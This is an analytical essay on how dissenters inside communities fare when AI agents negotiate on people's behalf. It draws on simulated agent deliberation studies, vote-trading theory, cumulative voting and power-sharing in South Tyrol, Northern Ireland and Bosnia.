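They compared ten ways of writing a statement for each of ten deliberations. Two AI judges looked at each user's profile and opinion and decided whether that user would feel better represented by the statement or by a standard AI-written one. The judges also scored each statement from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (draft legislation). The table gives both judges' results for the two methods at the extremes:

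| Method | Preferred to the standard statement | Can be acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank statements | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| One AI writes a statement, with instructions to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |

The specific statement's loss of representation was severe according to the first judge but small according to the second. No users rated the statements, so the size of the conflict remains uncertain.

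A statement can win wide acceptance by being vague. All 1,000 church members could sign a statement that medicine should respect human life, but the humanist association would learn nothing from it about what the church wants. A statement that the law should ban embryo editing within a year would be clear enough to negotiate over, but 300 members reject it. Low and colleagues suggest that a group could choose a widely accepted statement and then rewrite it to be more specific. The rewrite would have to settle the disagreement that the vague wording left open, so the dissenters could lose after their agents had already endorsed the original text.

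Anthis and colleagues ran into a similar problem. In 1,000 simulated discussions, agents representing simulated people wrote rules for governing large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The final policy included the rule a simulated person most wanted in 90% of cases. But a policy from a group that person had taken no part in also included it 69% of the time, so much of their satisfaction did not depend on having an agent in the discussion.

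### What gives an agent influence

To create real disagreement, Anthis and colleagues had five agents, each representing a simulated person, discuss how to split a fixed AI policy budget among four priorities. On privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and payment for personal data. Another AI, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget after each round and made the final decision.

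Across 5,947 discussions, an agent had more influence if it wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, asked for exact percentages or spoke later in each round. Among the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Whether an agent argued with logic or with emotion made no significant difference.

The researchers repeated the experiment using only Google's Gemini models. They measured influence by how much of the final budget overlapped with the one the person wanted, from 0 to 100 points. On average, a person's overlap was 75.0 with their own group's budget and 68.8 with budgets from groups they weren't in, so having an agent in the discussion was worth 6.2 points. Other changes had these effects:

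| Change | Gain in overlap |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | About 3.4 points |
| Lowest cooperativeness instead of highest | About 3.1 points |
| Asking for the person's exact percentages | 2.5 points |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | 2.1 points |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

The advantage of having a stubborn agent rather than an accommodating one was thus about half the advantage of having an agent at all. This is a problem for dissenters if agents are accommodating by default. The system's standard instructions tell agents to engage with other people's arguments and adjust their position when given a good reason. In a group where four agents disagree with the fifth, the fifth will hear the most reasons to change its position. Dissenters could ask for a more stubborn agent, but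 the advantage would presumably disappear if everyone did the same.

It seems unnecessary for a personal agent to exaggerate what its user wants. Agents that asked for more did no better than agents that asked for the right amount, and in the main experiment they did worse.

The study doesn't report separate results for people whose views were far from the rest of their group's. The average doesn't show how they fared, because a group can raise its average overlap by ignoring a dissenter. Suppose four people want to spend everything on surveillance limits and a fifth wants to spend everything on payments for data. If the group gives payments 20% of the money, the four each have an overlap of 80 and the dissenter has 20, for an average of 68. If the group gives payments nothing, the four each have 100 and the dissenter has 0, for an average of 80.

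The agents also had less power than a personal agent might have in a real negotiation. They could argue, but their instructions barred them from accepting or rejecting proposals on a person's behalf, so a dissenter had no veto and nothing to trade. The agents could get a dissenter a better budget only by persuading the Policy Writer or the other agents.

### How people rate agents of their own

Anthis and colleagues then tested the budget task on 746 Americans, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person went through three procedures in random order, each on a different topic in AI policy, and rated them at the end:

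| Procedure | What happened | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents that played other people | 7.6 |
| Personal agent | An agent interviewed the person, then debated for them with four other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI interviewed the person, read four simulated interviews and set the budget alone | 6.1 |

According to the study, personal agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction figure matches the results of a questionnaire that people filled in after each procedure. However, personal agents closed only a little over half of the gap in the final ratings above, and about 40% in ratings that people gave during the process. The remaining difference in fairness between personal agents and direct discussion was small enough to be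 due to chance.

People generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but perceived accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between having an agent and speaking for themselves. Some missed being involved after the interview. One felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and people whose agents were less cooperative were more favorable toward being represented, relative to speaking for themselves. The experiment didn't include a discussion with real people, but participants split evenly on whether they would prefer that or an agent.

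These results only indirectly support the claim that personal agents represent dissenters better. They don't show how satisfied people were when most of their group disagreed with them, and a dissenter may get a fair hearing and still lose. The single AI was also very different from a bloc agent. It divided a budget between four priorities after reading interviews with one real and four simulated people. These people didn't form a community with a shared outlook, and the AI had no other community to bargain with. It resembles a bloc agent only in turning members' views into a community's position. For that step, people seem to prefer having an agent argue for them to having one AI read everyone's interviews.

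### When companies and states have agents too

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit (2025) argues that companies and states will have AI agents too, and can pay for more computing power than individuals can. (Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could slowly lose their influence as AI takes over the work and decisions that now depend on them.) Today a company relies on human thinking, so one clever person can sometimes outwit it. A cheap personal agent would have a much harder time outwitting the best model that a large company can buy.

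Kulveit adds that equal agents wouldn't solve the problem. A company's agents can share information and follow one plan, while the agents of a thousand individuals have a thousand different goals. The same could be true inside a value community. The church could buy a powerful agent to represent its official position, while its 300 dissenters might have 300 cheap ones that have never communicated with each other.

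How much an agent's ability matters depends on how the parties decide. In a simple vote, even a very capable agent counts only once. Ability is a bigger advantage where an agent can persuade others, find loopholes or hold out for a better deal. The Gemini experiment is slightly reassuring, because the choice of model mattered less than whether an agent was stubborn. But those agents took turns, sent one message per round and left the final budget to a neutral writer. A company in a private negotiation would have no reason to accept such rules. Kulveit notes that nobody yet has a good theory of how differences in ability affect the bargains agents reach.

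The coordination problem may be easier to fix. Agents that can easily communicate with each other could find people with similar goals and form alliances, including across communities. In Krier's bargaining club for homeowners, for example, individuals could act together while keeping their own agents.

Even if Kulveit is right about the balance of power, dissenters don't necessarily do better with a bloc agent. A persistent minority has no influence over a winner-take-all bloc, however powerful its agent, so a weak agent of their own is an improvement. Kulveit also thinks personal agents would help somewhat. Kulveit's objection is stronger when the whole community faces the same outside opponent. If the church is negotiating with a drug company over a treatment, all 1,000 members want a low price, and the dissenters on embryo editing may be glad to have a single strong negotiator.

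Kulveit's remedy is a state-like institution that protects individuals' power. To help dissenters, it would need to guarantee their agents a place in negotiations with other communities. Otherwise, the humanist association might deal only with the church's official agent, since one negotiation is simpler than a thousand. The dissenters' agents could then argue only inside the church, where they are outnumbered 700 to 300.

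## Can dissenters from different communities gain by joining forces?

Dissenters who can negotiate outside their own community may find people there who want the same thing, and others who need their votes. Suppose two religious communities, P and Q, share a region. Each has 80 mainstream members and 20 dissenters, and everyone has one vote on each of two proposals. Issue 1 is a public clinic for embryo editing. The 40 dissenters badly want it and care about nothing else, while both mainstreams mildly oppose it. Issue 2 is a law that closes shops on Sundays, which P's mainstream wants and Q's mainstream doesn't. The table shows what each person would gain or lose, in points:

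| Group | If the clinic opens | If the Sunday law passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dissenters | +10 | 0 |
| 80 in P's mainstream | −1 | +5 |
| 80 in Q's mainstream | −1 | −5 |

A proposal needs 101 votes to pass. If both communities send bloc agents with a winner-take-all rule, the clinic loses by 200 votes to 0 and the Sunday law ties at 100 to 100, so neither passes. The agents cast the dissenters' 40 votes against the clinic, which is the only thing the dissenters want.

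With personal agents, the dissenters can vote for the clinic, but on their own they lose 160 to 40. The Sunday law splits the two mainstreams 80 to 80, so the dissenters' 40 votes can decide it. They offer P's mainstream those votes for the law in return for its 80 votes for the clinic, and both proposals pass 120 to 80. Each dissenter gains 10 points and each mainstream member of P gains 4.

If the Sunday law passed first, P's mainstream would have no reason to support a clinic it dislikes. The dissenters could guard against this by insisting on a single bill that covers both issues, or by using agents that can make binding promises.

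The same trade fails inside either community. When P settles its own position on the Sunday law, 80 of its members are in favour and none are against, so the mainstream doesn't need the other 20 votes to win. Under a winner-take-all rule, P's agent then casts those 20 votes for the law anyway, so the dissenters can't offer them in exchange for anything.

### Who pays, and how they can respond

Members of Q's mainstream lose 6 points each from the deal, 480 in total, while the dissenters gain 400 and P's mainstream gains 320. The 200 people are better off overall, but the trade doesn't guarantee this. If the clinic were worth only 3 points to each dissenter, they would still make the same deal, and the group would lose 40 points overall.

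Q's mainstream can respond with an offer of its own. It could promise to accept the Sunday law, and lend P the votes to pass it, if P's mainstream helps to defeat the clinic. Both mainstreams would be one point per person better off. But then the dissenters could go to Q's mainstream and offer to repeal the Sunday law in return for the clinic. A majority can overturn every possible outcome:

| Outcome | Each dissenter | Each of P's mainstream | Each of Q's mainstream | Who would overturn it |
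|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dissenters and P's mainstream, to pass both |
| Both pass | 10 | 4 | −6 | The two mainstreams, to keep only the Sunday law |
| Only the Sunday law | 0 | 5 | −5 | Dissenters and Q's mainstream, to have only the clinic |
| Only the clinic | 10 | −1 | −1 | The two mainstreams, to have neither |

Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle. Koehler proves in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* that vote trading is possible under the same conditions that produce such cycles. So if dissenters can win by trading votes, someone else can offer a trade that undoes the win.

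### Why unstable majorities can protect losers

The best-known argument for relying on shifting alliances comes from James Madison in *The Federalist 10* (1787), an essay supporting the proposed US constitution. Madison worried about factions, groups of citizens whose shared passion or interest threatens other people's rights or the public good. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction is more dangerous. Madison saw two ways to stop a majority faction, which were to prevent most people from sharing the same harmful motive at the same time or to make it hard for them to act together.

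Madison argued that a large republic contains more interests and religious sects, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone. If a majority does share one, its members will find it harder "to discover their own strength". By this reasoning, personal agents improve on bloc agents in the example because they turn two parties into three, none of which has a majority. But Madison wanted to stop majorities from doing harm, and he did not promise that minorities would get what they want.

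Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* connects Madison's argument to majority cycles through an example about taxes. Suppose three equal factions must raise $600 and start by paying $200 each. Two of them can agree to pay $100 each and leave $400 to the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, for instance one where that faction pays $50, the third pays $150 and the remaining faction pays $400. No faction can exploit another for long, because the victim can always break up the alliance. If there are only two factions, the larger one can make the smaller one pay its share permanently.

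The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) that this kind of instability, usually considered a defect of majority rule, may help keep democracies stable. People who lose a vote have a reason to keep taking part if they might be in the majority later.

Miller (1992) later made the argument more exact in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*. If one person lost every comparison between two outcomes, the majority's ranking would be the reverse of that person's. One person's ranking can't contain a cycle, so the majority's couldn't either. Therefore, when the majority's ranking does contain a cycle, nobody loses every comparison. This gives dissenters only limited protection, because a dissenter could win several comparisons and still dislike the final outcome.

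How evenly people share their defeats depends on whether the divisions between them overlap. Suppose 100 people split 60 to 40 on each of two issues:

| How the divisions overlap | Win both | Win one | Lose both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 40 people lose on both issues | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| The two divisions are unrelated | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| Different people lose on each issue | 20 | 80 | 0 |

The average person wins 60% of the time in every row, but persistent losers make up 40% of the group in the top row and none in the bottom row. When the issues divide people in unrelated ways, the share who lose on every issue shrinks as issues are added, to about 1% with five issues.

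When divisions are unrelated, people who are each in the minority on at least one issue can also unite to overturn the majority's position on both. Miller calls this a coalition of minorities, a term from the economist Anthony Downs. It succeeds only if enough people care more about the issue they are losing than the one they are winning. In the middle row, the 16 people who lose both issues need at least 35 of the 48 who lose one. If half of the 48 cared more about the issue they were winning, the coalition would have only 40 votes.

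Passionate dissenters, such as the carriers of a fatal disease, would easily meet this condition. But they need partners who also feel strongly about something they are losing, and in Miller's model there may be too few such people.

Dissenters also welcome cycles less once they have won. Law & Liberty points out that Madison himself complained elsewhere in *The Federalist* about unstable government, because no careful merchant invests in a business that the next law might forbid. A family partway through treatment at the new clinic would have the same complaint if another alliance closed it.

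### Letting voters choose their own constituency

Lani Guinier, a legal scholar and former civil rights lawyer, studied places where alliances don't shift. In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, she explains that winner-take-all elections seem fair because people expect reciprocity. They expect today's majority to treat the minority decently because some of the majority's supporters might defect and form a new majority with the minority. They also expect a group outvoted in one district to win in another. Neither expectation holds if the same group has a permanent majority everywhere.

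One remedy in the United States has been to draw districts in which a racial minority is the majority. In *Tests of Political Fairness*, Guinier objects that this lets the government assign people to groups. Guinier prefers cumulative voting, which gives each voter as many votes as there are seats and lets them put several on one candidate. People who share an interest can then vote together wherever they live, and voters in effect "redistrict" themselves at every election.

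This would suit dissenters who are scattered across communities. Suppose P and Q each elect three members of a joint council, and everyone has three votes. P's 20 dissenters can give one candidate 60 votes. P's mainstream has 240 votes, enough to give three candidates 80 each, so the dissenters elect nobody. The same happens in Q. If all 200 people instead elect the six members together, with six votes each, the 40 dissenters can give one candidate 240 votes. The two mainstreams have 960 votes, or 160 for each of six candidates, so the dissenters are sure of a seat. A constitution that let people vote only within an official group would prevent dissenters from combining their votes across communities.

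Cumulative voting has worked in practice as a way to win seats. Nearly two dozen places in Alabama had used it or a similar system for about a decade when Southern Changes' *Winning Fair Representation with Alternative Voting Systems* reviewed the results. Turnout rose, and Black representation increased about as much as it probably would have with single-member districts. However, these results don't show whether Black and White voters began to work together.

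### When every issue divides people along the same line

In the P and Q example, the dissenters win because the two mainstreams disagree. If the mainstreams agreed on every issue, including Sunday shopping, and the dissenters opposed them on all of it, the 40 dissenters would lose every vote by 160 to 40 even if they united.

All three classic arguments face problems here. Madison relies on a large society having many interests, but this one has a single permanent majority. Miller's coalition needs partners who are losing on other issues, and there are none. Guinier's proposal requires fewer assumptions, because cumulative voting gives the dissenters a seat even in a completely polarised society. But their representative would lose by five votes to one unless the council adopted rules for taking turns, which Guinier also favours.

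A footnote in the US Supreme Court's 1938 *Carolene Products* decision suggested that courts may need to give extra protection to "discrete and insular minorities". Law & Liberty interprets these as groups that can't form the usual alliances with other minorities and so can't overturn laws that oppress them.

Even a minority whose votes would decide an election can fail to find allies. Boston Review's *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a review of Guinier's book of that name, describes a hypothetical district with 45 White Democrats, 35 White Republicans and 20 Black voters. The Democrats need only six Black votes to win. But if a platform that attracts those six drives away ten of their White voters, the Democrats end up with 41 votes, fewer than if they had not tried. The reviewer doubts that better procedures can fix a conflict this deep. A value community's dissenters could have the same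 problem if potential allies consider them immoral.

More ordinary circumstances can also leave dissenters with nothing to offer. If P's mainstream had 110 members and Q's had 50, P's mainstream could pass the Sunday law alone and would ignore the 40 dissenters, even though there would be just as many of them and they would want the clinic just as much.

Most real dissenters also care about more than one issue and agree with their community on most of them. Q's 20 dissenters, for example, might want shops to stay open on Sundays. To join forces, they would then have to help pass a law they oppose, and their neighbours would know to blame them.

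### Trades that leave everyone worse off

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, show that vote trading can harm even the people who trade. Each trade benefits the traders but may harm everyone else, as the Sunday deal harms Q's mainstream. When everybody trades, people can lose more from others' deals than they gain from their own.

Suppose three equal groups, A, B and C, each have two projects of their own. A project gives its own group 3 points and takes 2 points from each of the other groups. Without trades, all six projects fail by two groups to one. Each pair of groups can agree to vote for one of each other's projects. The two partners then gain 3 − 2 = 1 point each, and the third group loses 2 + 2 = 4 points.

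| Deals made | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| A with B, and A with C | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| All three pairs | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each deal benefits the two groups that make it, whatever the others do. In the third row, B and C can each gain a point by trading with each other, but once they do, all three groups are worse off than if nobody had traded. Refusing to trade wouldn't protect a group, since the other two could still make their deal and leave it with −4.

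Riker and Brams conclude that occasional trading is probably good for society and that systematic trading can cause this paradox. Cheap AI agents would probably make trading much more systematic, because a personal agent could look for a deal on every vote, while a legislator may have time for only a few deals a month.

In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2021) review the later theory and find that vote trading and markets for votes are typically inefficient. They are more optimistic about systems such as storable votes, which would let dissenters concentrate their votes on the clinic without having to help pass a Sunday law.

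### How AI could help dissenters find allies

Dissenters have to find each other before they can trade. If one of P's dissenters confided in a random member of Q, there would be a four-in-five chance that the person disagreed with her, so many dissenters would keep quiet. Personal agents could compare their users' views privately and reveal a match only when both sides agreed.

Agents could also write the terms of an alliance. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, designed an algorithm for people who want to agree on a text, such as a community's constitution:

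1. Everyone starts alone, with a text close to what they ideally want.
2. An AI mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a text that lies between theirs, nearer to that of the larger one.
3. Members vote on whether to join a new coalition around that text. In the simplest version, they accept if they prefer it to the status quo.
4. The process repeats until one coalition contains a majority.

The researchers simulated this with 10 to 1,000 artificial participants. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote each participant's ideal text, a sentence of up to 15 words about how to deal with global warming. In each round, it wrote ten sentences that combined two coalitions' texts, and software chose the one closest in meaning to their weighted average. With three different sets of instructions, the process took about five rounds on average. It took 7.5 rounds when the model wrote only one sentence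 per round, and about 42 when it proposed random sentences.

Briman and colleagues also tested a rule they call coalition discipline, under which members can leave a coalition only if enough of its members approve the proposed text. If P required 50 approvals, its 20 dissenters could never leave to join Q's. The simulations always produced a majority without this rule, but with it, some failed to produce one within 10,000 rounds if participants accepted only texts they preferred to the status quo. The rule did bring the winning text closer, on average, to what its supporters wanted, but that average excludes everyone who didn't join the winning coalition.

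These simulations differ greatly from a negotiation between value communities. No people took part, and 15-word suggestions about global warming from a single model are probably easy to combine, unlike a ban on embryo editing and a right to it. The process also stops once it has a majority, so 101 people out of 200 could agree on a text that the other 99 hate. Briman and colleagues leave proportional influence for minorities to future work. The mediator also has to know what everyone wants, so dissenters would have to trust it with their secret.

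Stopping at the first majority would help the dissenters in P and Q. Starting from the status quo, the mediator could propose a text that includes both the clinic and the Sunday law. The dissenters and P's mainstream would accept it, and bargaining would end before Q's mainstream could make a counter-offer. So the rule for ending bargaining can matter as much to dissenters as their ability to find allies.

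AI would make it just as easy for majorities to organise. Madison counted on people in a large country struggling to discover that they shared a harmful aim. If the two mainstreams' agents could find each other in seconds, they could agree to vote against every proposal from the dissenters and settle their own disputes separately. This pact might not last, because each mainstream would be tempted to break it whenever it needed 40 more votes. Agents that can make binding promises would remove that temptation, so the technology that protects the dissenters' deal with P's mainstream could also help the two mainstreams exclude the dissenters.

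### When outsiders use dissenters against their community

Q's mainstream might see the Sunday deal as an attack by P that used 20 of Q's own members. The legal scholar David Schraub, who has written about this danger for marginalised groups, uses the term "dissident minority" for members who disagree with most of their group about something the group considers vital to its survival or equal standing. The term is narrower than "dissenter", which also covers people who disagree about less important matters. Schraub's main examples are Black conservatives in the United States and Jewish anti-Zionists.

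Other members often treat such people as traitors, but outsiders may give them attention far out of proportion to their numbers. Some outsiders sincerely want to defer to a group about its own concerns and don't know which of its members hold unusual views. Others want an excuse to ignore the rest of the group. A vulnerable group has good reason to fear this, because its opponents may take any visible disagreement as a sign that they needn't compromise.

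P's mainstream could exploit Q's dissenters by announcing that even members of Q want shops to close on Sundays, when those members had only traded away votes on a question they didn't care about. AI would make useful dissenters easier to find, because P's agent could contact everyone in Q, pick out the few who agree with P on each issue, and quote only them.

Schraub answers with a rule against tokenisation. Dissidents may hold any view and argue for it in public, but neither they nor their allies may treat a conversation with them as a substitute for engaging with the wider group. In one of his examples, a US government bureau considered in 1942 whether to end racial segregation in its cafeteria. Most of its Black employees wanted segregation to end, but managers picked their representatives from among older Black workers who preferred the existing arrangement. These representatives reported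 the majority's view instead of their own, and the bureau desegregated the cafeteria.

The Sunday deal seems compatible with this rule, because the 20 dissenters cast 20 votes and don't claim to speak for Q. P's announcement would break the rule. Personal agents could make such claims easier to refute if they published an accurate count, since everyone could see that 80 of Q's 100 members oppose the law.

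Relying on outsiders' goodwill is also risky for dissenters. Schraub describes how Tim Scott, then the only Black Republican in the US Senate, opposed a Republican nominee for a judgeship because of the nominee's record on race. The respect Scott had earned from his allies did little for him. Prominent Republicans attacked him, and only one Republican colleague joined him. But the Senate was so closely divided that their two votes were enough to defeat the nomination.

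The dissenters have a strong reply to the charge of betrayal. A group's majority can be wrong, even about the group's own interests. The legal scholar Derrick Bell faced a backlash in the 1970s for an article criticising the civil rights movement's strategy on school desegregation. The article later became a founding text of critical race theory. Raising the matter only within Q would also achieve little, because the dissenters would lose there by 80 to 20 and Q doesn't decide whether the clinic opens. Everyone else in the region may look for allies wherever they like, so a duty to stay silent outside Q would give these 20 people fewer political rights than their neighbours.

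This reply is weaker if Q is small and its rivals threaten something more serious than its shopping hours, such as its right to run its own schools. Even then, Q's mainstream has another way to keep its members' support. If it backs the clinic and Q's 20 dissenters vote against the Sunday law in return, the clinic opens and P can at best tie the vote on the law. Each of Q's mainstream members would lose 1 point under this deal, compared with 6 under the dissenters' deal with P.

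## What do power-sharing states show about people who do not fit their bloc?

The dissenters' deal with P's mainstream would be hard to repeat in a country where people split along the same line on nearly every issue. A group that expects to lose every vote there may prefer to fight or break away.

The Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart argued that such a country can remain a peaceful democracy if its main groups share power instead of competing for it. A consociational arrangement does this through four elements:

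- **Joint government:** every significant group has a place in the executive.
- **Group autonomy:** each group runs some of its own affairs, such as its schools.
- **Proportional shares:** groups receive seats, public jobs and money roughly according to their size.
- **Veto:** a minority can block decisions about its vital interests.

Lijphart considers shared executive power and group autonomy the primary features of power-sharing. Each group is somewhat like a community with one shared AI agent, since its leaders negotiate with other groups on its behalf. The guarantees that include the main groups can exclude people who fit none of them, which political scientists call the exclusion-amid-inclusion problem.

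### Should the law name the groups?

Corporate power-sharing names the entitled groups in law, while liberal power-sharing gives shares to whatever groups win votes. The difference affects all four elements:

| Element | Corporate version | Liberal version |
|---|---|---|
| Joint government | Posts for named groups | Posts for any party with enough votes |
| Autonomy | Regions for particular ethnic groups | A federal system for the whole country |
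| Proportional shares | Quotas for named groups | Proportional elections |
| Veto | For named groups' representatives | For any minority large enough to deny a supermajority |

Stojanović (2018), in *Political marginalization of “Others” in consociational regimes*, reports that Lijphart sees seven advantages in letting groups form themselves, including an equal chance to organise for people who reject ethnic politics. The only real drawback Lijphart finds is that a small group can't receive more than its votes earn. This might matter in a country like Burundi, where the 2005 constitution reserved 40% of lower-house seats for Tutsis, about 14% of the population, because proportional shares alone would have left them at the mercy of the Hutu majority.

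### Who gets left out?

Stojanović uses "Others" for everyone outside the main groups. These people have little in common, and their counterparts in a negotiation between value communities would differ as well:

| Who they are | Example | Counterpart among value communities |
|---|---|---|
| Members of minorities too small for a guaranteed share | Roma and Jews in Bosnia | A small sect without an agent at the table |
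| People of mixed background | The child of a Croat and a Serb | Someone who belongs to both the church and the humanist association |
| People who refuse the categories | "Ethnic objectors" in South Tyrol | The baptised woman who no longer believes but is still on the church's roll |

A Roma citizen of Bosnia isn't dissenting from her group when she complains that she can't become president. An objector is closer to a dissenter, because the state wants to assign him to a group he doesn't accept as his representative.

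The 300 church members who support embryo editing don't appear in this table. They accept the label but disagree about a policy, as a Croat might identify as Croat but think the Croat parties are wrong about taxes. That Croat is formally represented, so research on Others offers little evidence about people in this position.

Refusal is common among Others, at least in Bosnia. About 130,000 people, or 3.7% of the population, belonged to none of the three main groups in the 2013 census. Roughly 51,000 of them called themselves Bosnian, Yugoslav or something similar, and another 27,000 declined to answer. Fewer than 13,000 were Roma. (Fifty-five people declared themselves extraterrestrials.)

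### South Tyrol: declare a group or stay out of office

South Tyrol is an Italian province with three official language groups. In 2011, 69.4% of its people were in the German group, 26.1% in the Italian group and 4.5% in the group that speaks Ladin, an Alpine language. The groups divide public jobs in these proportions, so the province needs to know which group each person belongs to.

From 1981, South Tyrol's ten-yearly census asked everyone to declare a language group and kept the answers with people's names. Someone who declared themselves Italian could not run for a post reserved for German speakers until after the next census. Someone who refused to declare a group could not run at all, and might also miss out on public jobs and housing subsidies.

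Alexander Langer led the objectors. In 1981 he lost his job as a public school teacher. He later won a seat in the European Parliament, but in 1995 he could not run for mayor of Bolzano, the provincial capital, because he still had not declared a group.

The rules have become less strict. Since 1991, people have been able to declare themselves Others, although an Other who wants to run for office must "affiliate" with a group without claiming to belong to it. In 1999, Italy's highest court of appeal ruled that people can't lose the right to run for refusing to declare a group, but the ruling bound only the parties to the case. In 2005, Italy made the census answers anonymous and created a separate, optional declaration for people who want to use the quotas.

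The legal scholar Stefan Graziadei considers affiliation a fair compromise and thinks Bosnia could copy it. Affiliation would probably satisfy someone who only wants to hold office. It does less for someone like Langer, who objected to dividing public life by language and would still have had to take a place from one group's share.

The declaration takes effect only after 18 months, and people who want to change it must wait five years and then another two before the change counts. These delays make it harder to join whichever group has a vacancy. Burundi had no such protection. Some Hutus there ran for office as Tutsis to use the Tutsi quota, and although most people knew, the law offered no way to punish them.

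### Northern Ireland: votes that count once or twice

Under Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement, unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Voters do not have to declare a side, but after each election the 90 members of the Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or Other. In 2022, 37 registered as unionist, 35 as nationalist and 18 as Other.

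Most decisions need only a simple majority, but some important ones need "cross-community support". Thirty members can also demand it for an ordinary motion by signing a petition of concern. A motion has to pass one of two tests, shown here with the numbers required if everyone votes:

| Test | All 90 members | 37 unionists | 35 nationalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel consent | More than half (46) | More than half (19) | More than half (18) |
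| Weighted majority | 60% (54) | 40% (15) | 40% (14) |

A unionist's vote counts toward two of these totals, while an Other's counts toward only one. Suppose all 35 nationalists, all 18 Others and 14 unionists support a motion. It fails with 67 of 90 votes because it is one unionist vote short. If two of the Others had registered as unionists, 16 of 39 unionists would support the motion, and it would pass with the same 67 votes.

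The labels also determine who can block such a decision. Any 23 unionists or 22 nationalists can do so by themselves, but the 18 Others can't, and they are too few to lodge a petition of concern without allies. Unionist parties used a petition in January 2026 to defeat a motion about seeking observer status in the European Parliament, as agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* describes.

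Others can affect the overall total in a cross-community vote. If 19 unionists and 18 nationalists support a decision, it also needs the support of nine Others. Critics sometimes overstate how far Others are excluded. A commentator in agendaNi wrote that cross-community votes exclude them completely, and a man who challenged the system in court made a similar argument, according to Judiciary NI (2024).

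Still, in a 2014 survey of Northern Ireland that Stojanović cites, 40% of respondents said they were neither unionist nor nationalist, while 32% said they were unionist and 25% nationalist. Candidates who were neither won only 12% of Assembly seats in 2017 and 20% in 2022. The rules may contribute to this gap by giving unionists and nationalists more influence once elected, so people have more reason to vote for them.

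The Alliance Party is the largest party of Others, and its *Designation system at Stormont creates democratic deficit, says Armstrong* proposes a supermajority without bloc labels. With a two-thirds threshold, any 31 members could block a decision. All the unionists together could still do so, as could the 18 Others with 13 allies, but 23 unionists alone could not. The change would therefore help Others by taking some security from the groups the veto was meant to reassure.

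When labels affect who holds power, politicians can also manipulate them. In 2001, three Alliance members registered as unionists to help elect a First Minister, then changed back. Members can now change their label during a term only if they change party. Even so, FactCheckNI's *Could the UUP and SDLP change their designations* calculates that if one unionist and one nationalist party registered as Others, there would be 35 Others, 28 unionists and 27 nationalists. Alliance would then gain the right to choose the deputy First Minister without any voter having changed their mind.

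### Bosnia: victories in court, no change in the law

Bosnia's constitution is part of the Dayton Agreement, which ended the war there in 1995. It names three "constituent peoples": Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. The Presidency has one member from each people, and the House of Peoples, the upper house of parliament, has five from each. The Serb members of both bodies come from Republika Srpska, one of the country's two regions, and the Bosniak and Croat members come from the other, the Federation.

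People whom these rules exclude have gone to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg:

| Case | Who complained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sejdić and Finci (2009) | A Roma man and a Jewish man who could not run for the Presidency or sit in the House of Peoples | Discrimination |
| Zornić (2014) | A woman who declares herself only a citizen of Bosnia | Discrimination |
| Pilav (2016) | A Bosniak in Republika Srpska who could not run for the Presidency | Discrimination |
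| Kovačević (2025) | A voter who could not vote for the candidates he wanted | Inadmissible |
| Begić (2026, two judgments) | A member of parliament who declares no group and could not hold certain posts | Discrimination |

Zornić's case is especially relevant to people who refuse a label. The Court decided that the state could not bar her from running, whatever her reason for declaring no group. She might have had parents from two groups, or she might have wanted to identify only as a citizen. Pilav had an accepted label but lived in the wrong region to run under it.

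Slaven Kovačević complained as a voter. He lived in the Federation, so he could vote for a Bosniak or a Croat member of the Presidency but not for the Serb member. In 2023, a panel of the Court found discrimination by six votes to one. The government then took the case to the Court's Grand Chamber, which rejected his complaint on 25 June 2025.

The judgment, *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), gives two grounds. First, Kovačević had abused the right to apply to the Court by insulting its president and others and by being deceptive about his ethnicity. Second, he was not a victim in the legal sense, because he was challenging the whole electoral system and had not shown that it harmed him directly.

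The Grand Chamber therefore didn't decide that the voting rules were fair. Vanspauwen (2025), in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina [GC]* points out that the first ground was enough to end the case, and suspects that the Court added the second to discourage similar complaints. The Bosnian judge, who dissented, thought the Court had "effectively shut the door" on complaints by voters. This matters because most dissenters want to support somebody outside their own bloc rather than hold office themselves, and the Court declined to hear that complaint.

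People who want to hold office can still win their cases. Zlatan Begić sits in the lower house, which has no ethnic quota for its members but requires its chair and two deputy chairs to be a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. When two colleagues nominated him for one of these posts in 2022, the house didn't put his name to a vote. The Court found discrimination in *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026). In *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina (No. 2)* (2026), it found the same about the rules for the Federation's president and vice-presidents. Bosnia's Constitutional Court had already found those rules discriminatory, but the law didn't change.

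According to N1's *ECHR issues four rulings on BiH* (2026), the Court rejected two other complaints at the same time. In one, Begić argued that the House of Peoples should not have the same power as the lower house. The Court has therefore protected individuals who want a post but left the system of group representation in place.

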